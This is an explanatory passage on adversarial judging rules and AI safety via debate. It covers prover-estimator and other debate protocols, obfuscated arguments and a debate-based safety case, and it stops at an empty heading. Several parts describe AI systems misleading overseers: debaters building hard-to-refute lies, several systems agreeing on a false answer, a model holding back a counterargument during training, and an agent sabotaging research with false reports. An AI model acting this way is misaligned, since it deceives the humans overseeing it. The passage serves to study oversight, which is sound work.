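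If the right party has all three moves, it can no longer work out from its own moves what the other side has, so it must guess. The lower bound above for three moves against one shows that every rule then has an error of at least one in six. The random ranking has an error of one in four.

A similar loss could occur in a real dispute. A lawyer with one document may infer from it what the other side must be relying on, while a lawyer with a full archive may not know which part to use. The politician's ranking avoids this problem because a side's best submission does not depend on the opponent. The ranking's guaranteed error depends only on the number of options on each side.

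### Why a random verdict can help

The politician uses randomness only to draw up the ranking, and afterwards any two selections have a definite winner. A rule can instead leave the verdict to chance even after both parties have moved. Heckett and Conitzer show that this can also reduce errors, using an example that adds a fourth move to rock, paper and scissors. Both parties know each other's moves.

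| Probability | Right party has | Wrong party has |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | The move that beats the wrong party's | Rock, paper or scissors |
| 6% | Rock, paper and scissors | Those three and the fourth move |
| 4% | The fourth move | Rock, paper and scissors |

The judge keeps the usual rules for the first three moves to get the 90% right. In the 6% of cases, the wrong party can then win half the time by choosing among these three at random.

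The judge still has to decide what happens when the fourth move meets one of the others. If it always loses, the total error is 7%, because the wrong party wins half of the 6% of cases and all of the 4%. If it always wins, the error is 6%, because the wrong party wins all of the 6% and none of the 4%. If the judge tosses a coin, the wrong party wins half of each, and the error is 5%. Compared with always ruling against the fourth move, the coin adds no errors in the 6% of cases, because the wrong party wins half of them either way. No rule with fixed verdicts has an error below 5.6%.

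A judge who hears a single speaker gains nothing from random verdicts, and Glazer and Rubinstein's proof shows why this case differs from the one with two parties. Suppose a rule accepts some statements 30% of the time and others 80% of the time, and consider the speakers who cannot do better than 30%. If at least half of them deserve acceptance, the judge can raise their 30% to 80% without making more errors on average, and otherwise she can lower it to zero. Repeating this step removes every random verdict. This works because all the randomness in the outcome comes from the judge, so she can remove it. In the example with two parties, the wrong party's even chance of winning in the 6% of cases comes from the parties' random choices, and the judge cannot remove it without spoiling the other 90%.

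Randomness also has no value in the disputes that Ben-Porath and colleagues study. These are disputes over a post or a budget, in which each party can show all its evidence and knows nothing about the others' cases.

### What the politician must promise, check and know

Heckett and Conitzer assume that the politician can commit to any rule. This assumption may be less demanding for the ranking, because a politician who wants the right answer has a reason to keep her promise to use it. A party that submits a low-ranked selection probably had few to choose from, so the higher-ranked selection is evidence about who has more examples. She still has to announce the ranking beforehand so that the economists know which selections to look for. The promise is harder to keep if she already favours one side, or if she has to tell voters that a random list decided her policy.

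In a debate with turns, a judge cannot apply some rules even if she keeps every promise. Suppose the first party says "left" and the second replies "left". The second party may have planned to say "left" whatever happened, or to copy the first. The judge sees the same debate in both cases, so she cannot treat the two plans differently, although the table of moves would let her. Whether the low error rates hold under this restriction is an open problem.

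Both methods also require someone to check the examples. If nobody did, each economist would submit the highest-ranked selection on the list, genuine or not, and the result would not depend on the evidence. Suppose partial checking lets the wrong economist pass off 16 doubtful cases as support, in addition to 8 genuine ones, while the right economist uses only 32 genuine ones. The wrong economist then has 10,626 possible selections, and the error under the ranking rises from 0.19% to 23%.

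The parties must also search thoroughly. If the right economist searched only 700 of the 35,960 selections and the wrong one searched all 70, the error would be 9%.

The politician needs the probabilities of the scenarios to find the best possible rule, but she can draw a random ranking without them. The average error of a random ranking depends only on how many options each side turns out to have. Drawing the ranking at random also protects her from choosing a criterion that happens to favour one side. For example, a preference for countries with seven-letter names might favour one economist.

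### When the wrong side has more to say

In the minimum wage example, the economist with more historical cases has the stronger case by definition. In many other disputes, the number of arguments is only a rough guide to who is right, and the side with more arguments may be wrong.

Suppose an inspector says a bridge is unsafe and its owner says it is safe. The owner has 32 reports of sound girders, and the inspector has 8 reports of a growing crack in the same girder. All 40 reports are genuine, and the bridge is unsafe. If each side submits four reports under a random ranking, the owner wins 99.8% of the time. Highlighting would favour the owner even more.

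Any random order favours the party with more selections to choose from, whether the higher-ranked or the lower-ranked selection wins. If the lower-ranked one won, the owner would look for its lowest-ranked selection, and with 35,960 to choose from it would still almost always beat the inspector.

If the wrong side has the 32 examples in a tenth of disputes, the ranking's error rises from 0.2% to about 10%, and nearly all of that error comes from those disputes. Asking for more examples would increase the advantage of the side that has more of them and could not bring the error below 10%.

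A judge who understands bridges could instead use a rule that one report of a growing crack beats any number of reports about sound girders. The general model allows this because the judge can name the right winner in each scenario without counting arguments. But she must then know which facts are decisive, whereas the random methods require only that she can check whether each example is genuine.

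## AI debate with unlimited debaters

In the dispute over five weekdays, the judge made no mistakes once A could make a large claim and B could refute it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a similar method for supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check. Two systems argue over an answer, and a human who knows less than either picks the winner. The stronger case here is the one for the true answer. The mathematical argument for the proposal assumes that both systems have unlimited computing power.

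Both systems see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each system tries to maximise its chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. Developers would train a model by having it play against a copy of itself, as they have done for Go. After training, people could use the answers without running the debates.

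For example, the judge asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska. The debate follows a single line of argument and leaves out other considerations, such as the beaches and the weather. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about which opening move is best. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting.

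### From a large claim to one checkable step

Their example of a narrowing debate is about counting prime numbers. Suppose the judge can tell whether a single number is prime but has no time to check a whole range. Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Her split | True split | Bob disputes |
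|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

The judge divides 15 by 3 and rules for Bob. If a total is false, at least one of its halves is also false, so Bob always has something to dispute. If Alice had said six and split it correctly each time, every path would have ended at a number she had classified correctly. Each round halves the range, so 100 rounds are enough for the more than 10³⁰ numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, and the judge checks 100 additions and one number.

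Alice can say anything about the totals, but because the judge can check the last number, the babbling argument does not apply.

### Which questions a debate can settle

The judge works in polynomial time, so the number of steps she needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The questions she can settle alone form the class P. If Alice may make one statement, such as a finished timetable that satisfies a list of conditions, the judge can settle the questions in NP. If Bob may reply, she can settle questions one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. For example, a judge who can compare any two destinations could then find the best one in the world, because if Alice named any other, Bob could win by naming the best one.

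Each further statement adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. One such question is which player wins a game of Go with a limit on turns.

Irving and colleagues prove this from a textbook theorem. Every question in PSPACE can take the form "Can Alice make a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on, so that the judge's quick check returns yes?" This describes a game with perfect information, in which Alice has a winning strategy if the answer is yes and Bob has one if it is no.

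Halving also explains why the textbook theorem holds. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ different states, so it either finishes within that many steps or repeats itself forever. Alice claims that the computation ends in "yes" and writes down the state of the memory halfway through. Bob disputes one of the halves, and she writes down the state in the middle of that half. After about m rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. With 1,000 bits of memory, the computation could take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps, but the debate takes about 1,000 rounds.

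The judge does not have to read the whole debate. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues' (2026) *Debate is efficient with your time*, Alice also writes out every step of the judge's own check, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's pointer and the three values involved in that step, which total 33 bits if the check would take a circuit of about a billion logic gates.

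### What the proof assumes about debaters and judge

The debaters, Alice and Bob, need extraordinary knowledge: Alice must know the state of a computation after an astronomical number of steps, and Bob must know which half of her account is false. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. When debaters have limited computing power, a false argument may contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, and later protocols try to solve it.

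The proof also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that 15 is prime. Alice can then claim seven primes and always put the extra one in the half that contains 15. Bob cannot beat her, because every path ends at a claim that is correct or that the judge wrongly accepts. If she honestly claims six, Bob wins by leading the debate to 15. An error about one number in 16 therefore makes the verdict wrong every time. At best, the debate finds the answer the judge would reach by checking everything herself with the same mistakes.

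Irving and colleagues worry especially about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. They suggest remedies such as a majority vote among several judges, but leave the question of whether human judges are good enough to experiments.

Halving can also fail when a process involves chance. If Alice is describing a simulated storm, she can choose the random disturbances so that each step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely, which leaves Bob with no single step to dispute.

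### An early test with images

Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing non-black pixels to the judge. They could not lie about a pixel, but one of them had to argue for the wrong digit.

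| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column exaggerates the benefit of debate, because the judge only had to compare two digits in a debate but chose among ten without one. In the third column, the debate judge also chose among ten digits, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. The gains there were 11.5 and 15 percentage points, which is still substantial, since the liar was choosing pixels to mislead the judge.

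Many successful lies made the judge see an 8 or a 9. The honest debater could not reveal black pixels, which might have shown the gap that distinguishes a 5 from an 8.

The debaters chose each pixel using a search, not a learned strategy. The search tried 10,000 continuations and could consult the judge about the results. The experiment is therefore evidence about nearly optimal play against one fixed judge, but it provides little evidence about training. Researchers have since tested debates in words with both human and AI judges, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

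### Too few rounds for the truth

Kovařík and Carey's 2019 paper, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studies a judge who has time for only a few arguments. It defines the debate error as the distance between the true answer and the answer that wins. A debate is truth-promoting if this error is zero in every equilibrium.

In the main model, each party reveals one fact per round and cannot lie. The judge updates her beliefs correctly on each fact but ignores why the party chose it. The party whose answer is closer to her final belief wins. The true answer is what she would believe if she knew every fact.

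When the facts are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor. Suppose the judge is estimating the probability that a painting is genuine and starts at 50%. If we measure strength in doublings, evidence of strength 2 multiplies the odds by four. The evidence for the painting has strengths 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the evidence against it has strengths 4 and 1. Each party plays its strongest evidence first and reveals irrelevant facts once that evidence runs out.

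| Rounds | Evidence for, minus evidence against | Judge's final belief | Debate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 4 = −2 | 20% | 69 points |
| 2 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 33% | 56 points |
| 3 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 67% | 22 points |
| 4 | 7 − 5 = 2 | 80% | 9 points |
| 5 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 89% | 0 |

With one or two rounds, the judge ends up on the wrong side. The third round corrects this, and the fifth brings her to the true answer of 89%. The error comes from the evidence she hasn't heard. After one round, that evidence has a total strength of 6 for the painting and 1 against, so her odds are five doublings too low. Both parties can foresee where she will end up, so in a one-round debate they both answer 20% from the start, and their agreement is not evidence that the answer is right.

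Kovařík and Carey prove that if a question depends on at most N facts, N rounds are enough, because either party can reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant fact, the error can be as large as possible. They describe three ways in which a debate can go wrong:

- **One side has more to prove.** A machine is safe only if all ten of its parts are sound, and each part has an even chance of being sound. In fact they all are. After seven rounds, the honest party has shown seven sound parts, the opponent has shown only irrelevant facts, and the judge thinks the machine is safe with probability 1/8.
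- **The judge keeps changing her mind.** A lamp is on if an odd number of hidden switches are up. The judge expects most switches to be down, so each one revealed to be up reverses her view, and the last speaker has an advantage.
- **One side stalls.** The dishonest party reveals an alarming and unusual fact, and the honest party has to spend one or more turns on an equally unusual explanation. With enough of these, the honest party runs out of time.

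One suggested check is whether the result changes when the parties speak in the opposite order. If the judge would end at 30% in one order and 70% in the other, at least one of these optimal answers must be 20 or more points from the truth. But an answer can be inaccurate even if the order makes no difference. This happens in the painting debate, where the error with one round is 69 points.

The parties in this model can only reveal facts, so they cannot make the larger claims that kept the prime-counting debate short. Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to the success of real debates. If the honest party could claim that all ten parts were sound, the opponent would have to name a broken one, and a single inspection would decide the debate. For the lamp, a party could claim a total number of raised switches and defend it by repeatedly halving the group of switches in dispute.

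### Several systems answering in turn

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models any number of AI systems that know which of two answers is true. They answer one after another, and each hears the earlier answers. If they all agree, the human accepts their answer. Otherwise, each system presents evidence for its answer in every round, and the human chooses the better-supported answer. One of the systems that gave the chosen answer, picked at random, wins a reward of 1. Each system also has a very slight preference about whether the human is right.

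With three systems, the answer with two supporters wins. Suppose all three would slightly prefer the human to be wrong. Backward induction gives the following result:

1. If the first two disagree, the third has an even chance of the reward whichever it joins. Its slight preference decides, so it gives the false answer.
2. If the first has told the truth, the second can agree, in which case the third will too, and each has a one-third chance of the reward. By giving the false answer, which the third will then support, the second has a chance of one-half. It therefore lies.
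3. The first can foresee that telling the truth would leave it alone with the losing answer, so it lies, and the others join it.

The systems all give the human the same false answer. If they slightly preferred the human to be right, the same reasoning would lead them all to give a true answer.

If two systems disagree, there is one on each side, so the outcome depends on the evidence. If the truth is even slightly easier to argue for, the second system can answer a lie with the truth and take the whole reward, so the first tells the truth and the second agrees. If falsehood is slightly easier to argue for, both lie. Sornwanee proves that with more systems, the result still depends on which answer is easier to argue for if their number is even, but depends on the systems' slight preference if it is odd. The proof requires a long debate, and both the preference and the difference in how easy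 the answers are to argue for must be small.

The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so every system must correctly predict what the later ones would do. Sornwanee thinks superintelligent systems would probably do this because the reasoning is simple. But with three systems, if the second is less than two-thirds sure how the third would break a tie, it does better to repeat the first system's answer and accept a one-third chance of the reward. The first system's preference then decides the outcome instead of the third's. If the first and third systems have different preferences, this doubt can turn a unanimous true answer into a unanimous false one.

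### Finding the honest strategy

Even if honesty is the winning strategy, training may not find it. Irving and colleagues list honesty winning and training reaching optimal play as separate hopes, and say they know of no theory explaining why self-play should reliably reach optimal play. They describe a possible cycle in which both systems become honest and lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer need it, and then a copy that starts lying again beats them.

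*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) addresses part of this problem with algorithms for learning an equilibrium when there are too many possible arguments to list. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues object that such work assumes the equilibrium answer is correct and leaves out the problem of learning what convinces the judge.

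In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round. A proposer gives an answer and one of two arguments. The judge always reaches the right verdict when given the sound argument, but adopts whatever answer the responder gives when given the other. The proposer knows neither the right answer nor which argument is sound, so it starts by picking an answer and an argument at random and keeps both until it loses.

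If the responder always contradicts the proposer, the proposer finds the right combination after an average of 1.5 losses. But if the responder always agrees, a proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument never loses and never changes. The proposer starts this way a quarter of the time, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong, even though an honest winning strategy exists throughout.

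A common way to judge strategies is by their losses against the worst possible opponent. This standard does not rule out a responder that always agrees, even though that seems like an obvious mistake, because every responder loses every round against a proposer that already knows the right combination. Lechner and colleagues therefore count only the losses that the responder could have avoided. By that standard, the responder should always contradict the proposer, which solves the problem in this example.

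Training may also fail because a system avoids strategies that would earn it high rewards. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that never tries a good counterargument, to keep humans from learning about it. They call for separate evidence that training has come close to an equilibrium and that systems are mostly honest in such an equilibrium. They do not yet know how to guarantee the first. One test they suggest is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward does not fall much, that is evidence that she was not holding back.

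## AI debate when debaters have limited computing power

If Alice lies about the result of a long computation, Bob can expose the lie by repeatedly halving the computation, but only if he can tell which half of her account is false. Real AI systems cannot always tell, and a dishonest debater can exploit this.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes debates in which people acted as debaters and judges under the rules of the 2018 proposal. The researchers changed the rules to fix several weaknesses, but they could not fix one. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

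Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps. Each step is a substantial claim that the judge could assess only after further debate. Exactly one step is false, and neither debater knows which. Her opponent, Bob, may have other reasons to be sure the answer is wrong, but the rules let him challenge only one step. If he picks at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false one. Otherwise, Alice defends a true step and wins.

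The judge can't solve this by taking Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument with 1,000 steps, and the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) repeats an example from Barnes in which Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Whichever range Bob challenges, she divides it into ten again. Both debaters have run the test and know that she is lying, but under these rules Bob can prove it only by finding a factor. In Maher's games on argument graphs, a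 party could likewise lose because finding the winning move was too hard.

### Writing out the whole argument

One repair is to require steps small enough for a person to judge directly. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out her full argument in such steps, and Bob then names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it relies on, and Alice wins if the step is correct.

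Bob can always find an error because he can check every step himself. If the argument has T steps, an honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T. The guarantee holds even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, because computing power cannot make a false step true. Since the honest side wins whatever its opponent does, honesty is a dominant strategy.

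This protocol covers any question whose answer a person could verify by reading a complete argument, as long as the argument's length grows only polynomially with the question's. Alice may also have to produce a solution, such as a plan, before arguing for it.

People often disagree about individual steps, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues add a version with probabilities. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of its methods. She predicts that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in the study. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

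This version needs a further condition, because many small errors in such predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. The condition is that shifting every prediction by one percentage point can shift the probability of the final answer by at most K points. The number of ratings needed then grows with K², but not with the length of the argument. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol still require about 20 million ratings for one disputed step. They guarantee the honest side only a 60% chance of winning, though repeating the debate can raise that chance. These constants make the proof work, but they give little indication of how many ratings a practical version would need.

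A more basic difficulty, which *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, is that an argument may be far too long to write out in a form people can judge, even when an AI system's own reasoning is short. If each claim rests on ten smaller ones, for eight levels, the full argument ends in 100 million small claims.

Recursive debate, which pursues one objection at a time, would visit only one claim at each level. Suppose Alice has written a large piece of software. Bob says that one function returns a wrong value, then that the fault lies in a call to a library, and finally that the company runs a different version of the library from the one in Alice's documentation. The judge only has to check which version the company runs. But recursive debate brings back the large steps, which make the obfuscated argument possible again.

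### Making Alice find the error

In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the large steps but no longer require Bob to locate the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
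3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, and an agreed rule works out what they imply for the claim. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. At the last level, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the judge's answer.

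Suppose Alice presents a false argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is flawed, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of zero and each step a probability of 99.9%. Alice can do no better than choose a step at random and say that his probability for it is too low. She gains 0.001 if the step is sound, which happens 999 times in 1,000, and loses 0.999 if it is flawed, so her average gain is zero.

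However, Bob can give the same probabilities when all 1,000 steps are true. Alice then gains only 0.001, whichever step she chooses. To prevent this, the protocol requires her argument to be stable. An argument is stable with factor ρ if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities can change the conclusion's probability by at most ρ × ε. When the conclusion needs all 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000.

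By contrast, suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the judge will accept what most of the studies find. The conclusion fails only if at least 17 of the 66 are flawed. To deny it while spreading his doubts evenly, Bob has to give each of the 66 about a 26% chance of being flawed. The factor ρ is therefore about 4.

The rewards depend on ρ and grow from one level to the next, so that Bob loses more when Alice exposes a lie than he gained by telling it. With ρ set to 4 and a single split into subclaims, Alice earns 1/16 if Bob honestly agrees with a true claim. If he falsely denies that the drug works, she can earn 0.26 by choosing a study that he has undervalued. If he falsely denies the conclusion of the 1,000-step argument, she earns only 0.001, so Bob benefits from lying.

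Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice earns at least a fixed average amount against any Bob, provided she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. They also prove, without assuming stability, that for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob with comparable computing power makes her average reward fall as she gives more wrong answers. Together, the results give a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits first. In every such equilibrium, she answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is a chosen tolerance.

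The protocol covers questions for which a person with enough time could check a written proof of the right answer, whether that answer is yes or no. Alice must also know a stable way to split the proof, but she never has to write out the whole proof.

Bob's computing power is "comparable" only if Alice splits each claim into a few subclaims. The proof's limit on his computation includes a factor of q × 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about 1,500 for three subclaims and over 10 billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob by a method that requires the right answers, so it shows that a good Bob exists but not how to find him. A July 2026 revision corrects a mistake in the definition of stability that made an earlier version of the main theorem wrong.

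### One random check

Li and colleagues cover the same stable arguments with simpler moves. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the last level, a human judge checks the remaining claim.

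In one example, Alice defends a statistical assumption in her social science research. The judge will accept it if a majority of the published papers are sound and support it. Alice lists two-thirds of the papers as meeting this standard. If there is no such majority, she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, and so at least a quarter of her list. Bob can then catch her with probability at least ¼ by picking one paper from the list at random, without knowing which ones she has misreported.

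If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one misreported paper could reverse the majority, and a random check would find it only one time in 50. Bob wins by showing that the claim is too sensitive to a single error.

| Supporting papers Alice lists, out of 99 | Fewest she has misreported if the majority is false | Chance that one check catches her | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
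| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column is ρ, the same quantity as in prover-estimator debate, where it is called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of the weights of all the subclaims. With 66 papers on the list, each weighs 1/17, and the total is about 3.9.

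Bob then picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, so if the conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. The weights can differ. For example, if the conclusion also required one laboratory result, that result alone would have a weight of 1, the total would be 4.9, and Bob would check that result about one time in five.

Deciding whether a paper is sound may itself require argument, so the debate can have several levels. With d levels, Bob catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, this probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 290 debates are enough to catch a false conclusion 99% of the time. If Alice splits each claim into 99, checking everything would require judging nearly a million final claims.

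The number of debates needed therefore grows roughly as ρ^d, and Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if it can only ask for human judgements one at a time. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4 at every split, any method that is right 99% of the time needs at least 63 judgements. This holds even if the judge sees the whole argument and an honest Bob helps. A liar needs false answers in only a few places and can put them where the judge is least likely to look.

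The limit also includes judgements that Bob predicts for himself. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgement when the judge's answers don't vary, but Bob has to go through the whole argument to find the step to dispute. To beat the limit, a method would have to use knowledge of how people reach their judgements, not just the judgements themselves.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single AI system and no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, one of them works when errors in a small fraction of the human judgements cannot change the result, which is a special case of low sensitivity. But this protocol requires a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas in a debate Alice can choose how to split her claims as she goes.

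This analysis treats the human judge's answers as correct by definition. Repeating the debate 290 times catches a liar because a single loss counts against her. But if the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would also lose at least one of the 290 debates about 95% of the time.

### What a dominant strategy adds

In this protocol, an honest Alice with a stable argument wins whatever Bob does, and Bob's rule for picking subclaims doesn't need to depend on what Alice does. Li and colleagues therefore describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both. This is slightly too strong for a single debate, because if Bob knew which paper Alice had misreported, he would do better to pick that one. The difference becomes negligible with enough repetitions.

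The Stackelberg guarantee is weaker because it ensures only that Bob has a good reply to each of Alice's strategies, possibly a different one for each. For example, the café owner with time to prepare only one reply could answer either of the claimant's documents, but no single reply beat both.

Alice keeps changing during training, so a Bob trained against one version of her may lose to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. But when honesty is dominant, each debater can learn a strategy that stays good as the other changes. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable, although they have not tested it.

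Their guarantee also holds for each question separately. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only a low average error, so its wrong answers could fall mostly on the most important questions.

### True claims without a stable argument

A mathematical proof usually fails if any step fails, so if Alice presents 1,000 steps side by side, the sensitivity is 1,000. Repeatedly splitting the proof in half would not reduce the total. Each split would have a sensitivity of only 2, but she would need ten levels, and the sensitivities would multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Narrow majorities have the same problem. If exactly 50 of 99 papers support an assumption, an honest count is as sensitive as a dishonest one.

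Alice needs only one stable argument, so she may be able to find a different one. A programmer can supply overlapping tests, so the case for the software doesn't depend on any single test. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could provide proofs a computer can check and use debate only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

Alice loses if she knows no stable argument for a true claim, even when both debaters know that she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this errs on the side of safety, because the protocol cannot distinguish her argument from a false one of the same form. Buhl and colleagues expect the protocol to give no answer to such questions.

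Whether it is safe also depends on what else Alice can say. Suppose 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, the limit on ρ is 4, and Alice must answer yes or no in a single debate under the rules of Li and colleagues. If she truthfully says yes, Bob wins at once. If she says no and lists 66 papers as not supporting the assumption, 17 of those entries are false, but a random check catches her only 26% of the time, so she would usually win by lying. With 16 debates, Bob would catch the lie more than 99% of the time, and Alice would do best to decline to answer if the rules allowed it.

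### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Buhl and colleagues consider what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their setting is an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results. The developer has to defend four claims:

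- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.
- In such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
- Further training during use keeps that share small.
- Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim depends on the debate protocol. Honesty must be the best strategy for debaters with realistic computing power, so obfuscated arguments must not win. Human judges must also reward correct answers reliably enough, and the protocol is useful only if most relevant questions have stable arguments.

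To support the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues limit what the agent can do. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back a report, after which the company resets the datacentre. A low average error rate may be enough in this setting, but not for a system that could cause a disaster with a single action. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines.

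The first claim is hard to check, because a system may hold back during training. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, developers can tell whether prover-estimator training has succeeded by looking at Alice's average reward, which falls below a known threshold if she often answers wrongly. But this works only if Bob has learned to play well, since Alice would also get a high reward against a weak Bob. The threshold can also be tiny, at about 0.0002 when ρ is 4 and the depth is 5. A single debate can change Alice's reward by as much as 1, so checking whether her average is below that threshold would take a very large number of debates.

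Lechner and colleagues ask how debaters learn what convinces the judge when they have only the verdicts to go on. In their example with a proposer and a responder, training worked once the responder tried to avoid every avoidable loss. Another of their examples shows that opposed debaters can do badly even with that aim. The judge asks two kinds of question:

- For some questions, everyone knows that the answer is no, but only one of two possible arguments for it withstands a reply. Which one it is changes unpredictably, so the proposer can expect to lose half of these debates.
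- One other question keeps coming back. The debaters don't know its answer at first, but the judge always announces the right answer at the end.

A proposer that guesses at random whenever the second, recurring question comes up also loses half the time. It does as well as possible by a standard that considers only the worst case, because it could not avoid losing half of the debates of the first kind. But if the judge asks only the recurring question, half of the proposer's answers are wrong, while cooperating debaters, who share the aim of answering correctly, make at most one mistake. I read this as an objection to the worst-case standard more than to having debaters oppose each other, because a proposer that also tried to do well on easy questions would learn the answer after one verdict.

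The results on unreliable judges are more worrying. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each guess, k wrong pieces of feedback lead to only slightly more than k mistakes when k is large. Debaters never see the right answer, only whether a particular exchange convinced the judge. In one example, cooperating debaters average fewer than nine mistakes if the judge is reliable, however long the training lasts. If the judge averages 100 wrong verdicts, every strategy averages at least 150 mistakes. For some harder problems, where even the best debaters make d mistakes while learning from a reliable judge, k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d.

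These figures apply to debaters that learn about the judge only from verdicts. A language model has already learned a good deal about human judgement before debate training begins, and doubly-efficient debate relies on this by assuming the debaters can predict the judge's answers. The more accurate a model's initial predictions are, the less a few wrong verdicts should distort them.

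## Experiments on whether the correct side wins

Proofs about AI debate assume that debaters find their best strategies and, in most cases, that the judge's answers are correct by definition. Models of courts assume that parties lie or hide evidence whenever it benefits them, and that judges draw the right conclusions from silence. Experimenters have put people, and later language models, in these roles to see how they behave.

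### Two kinds of court in the laboratory

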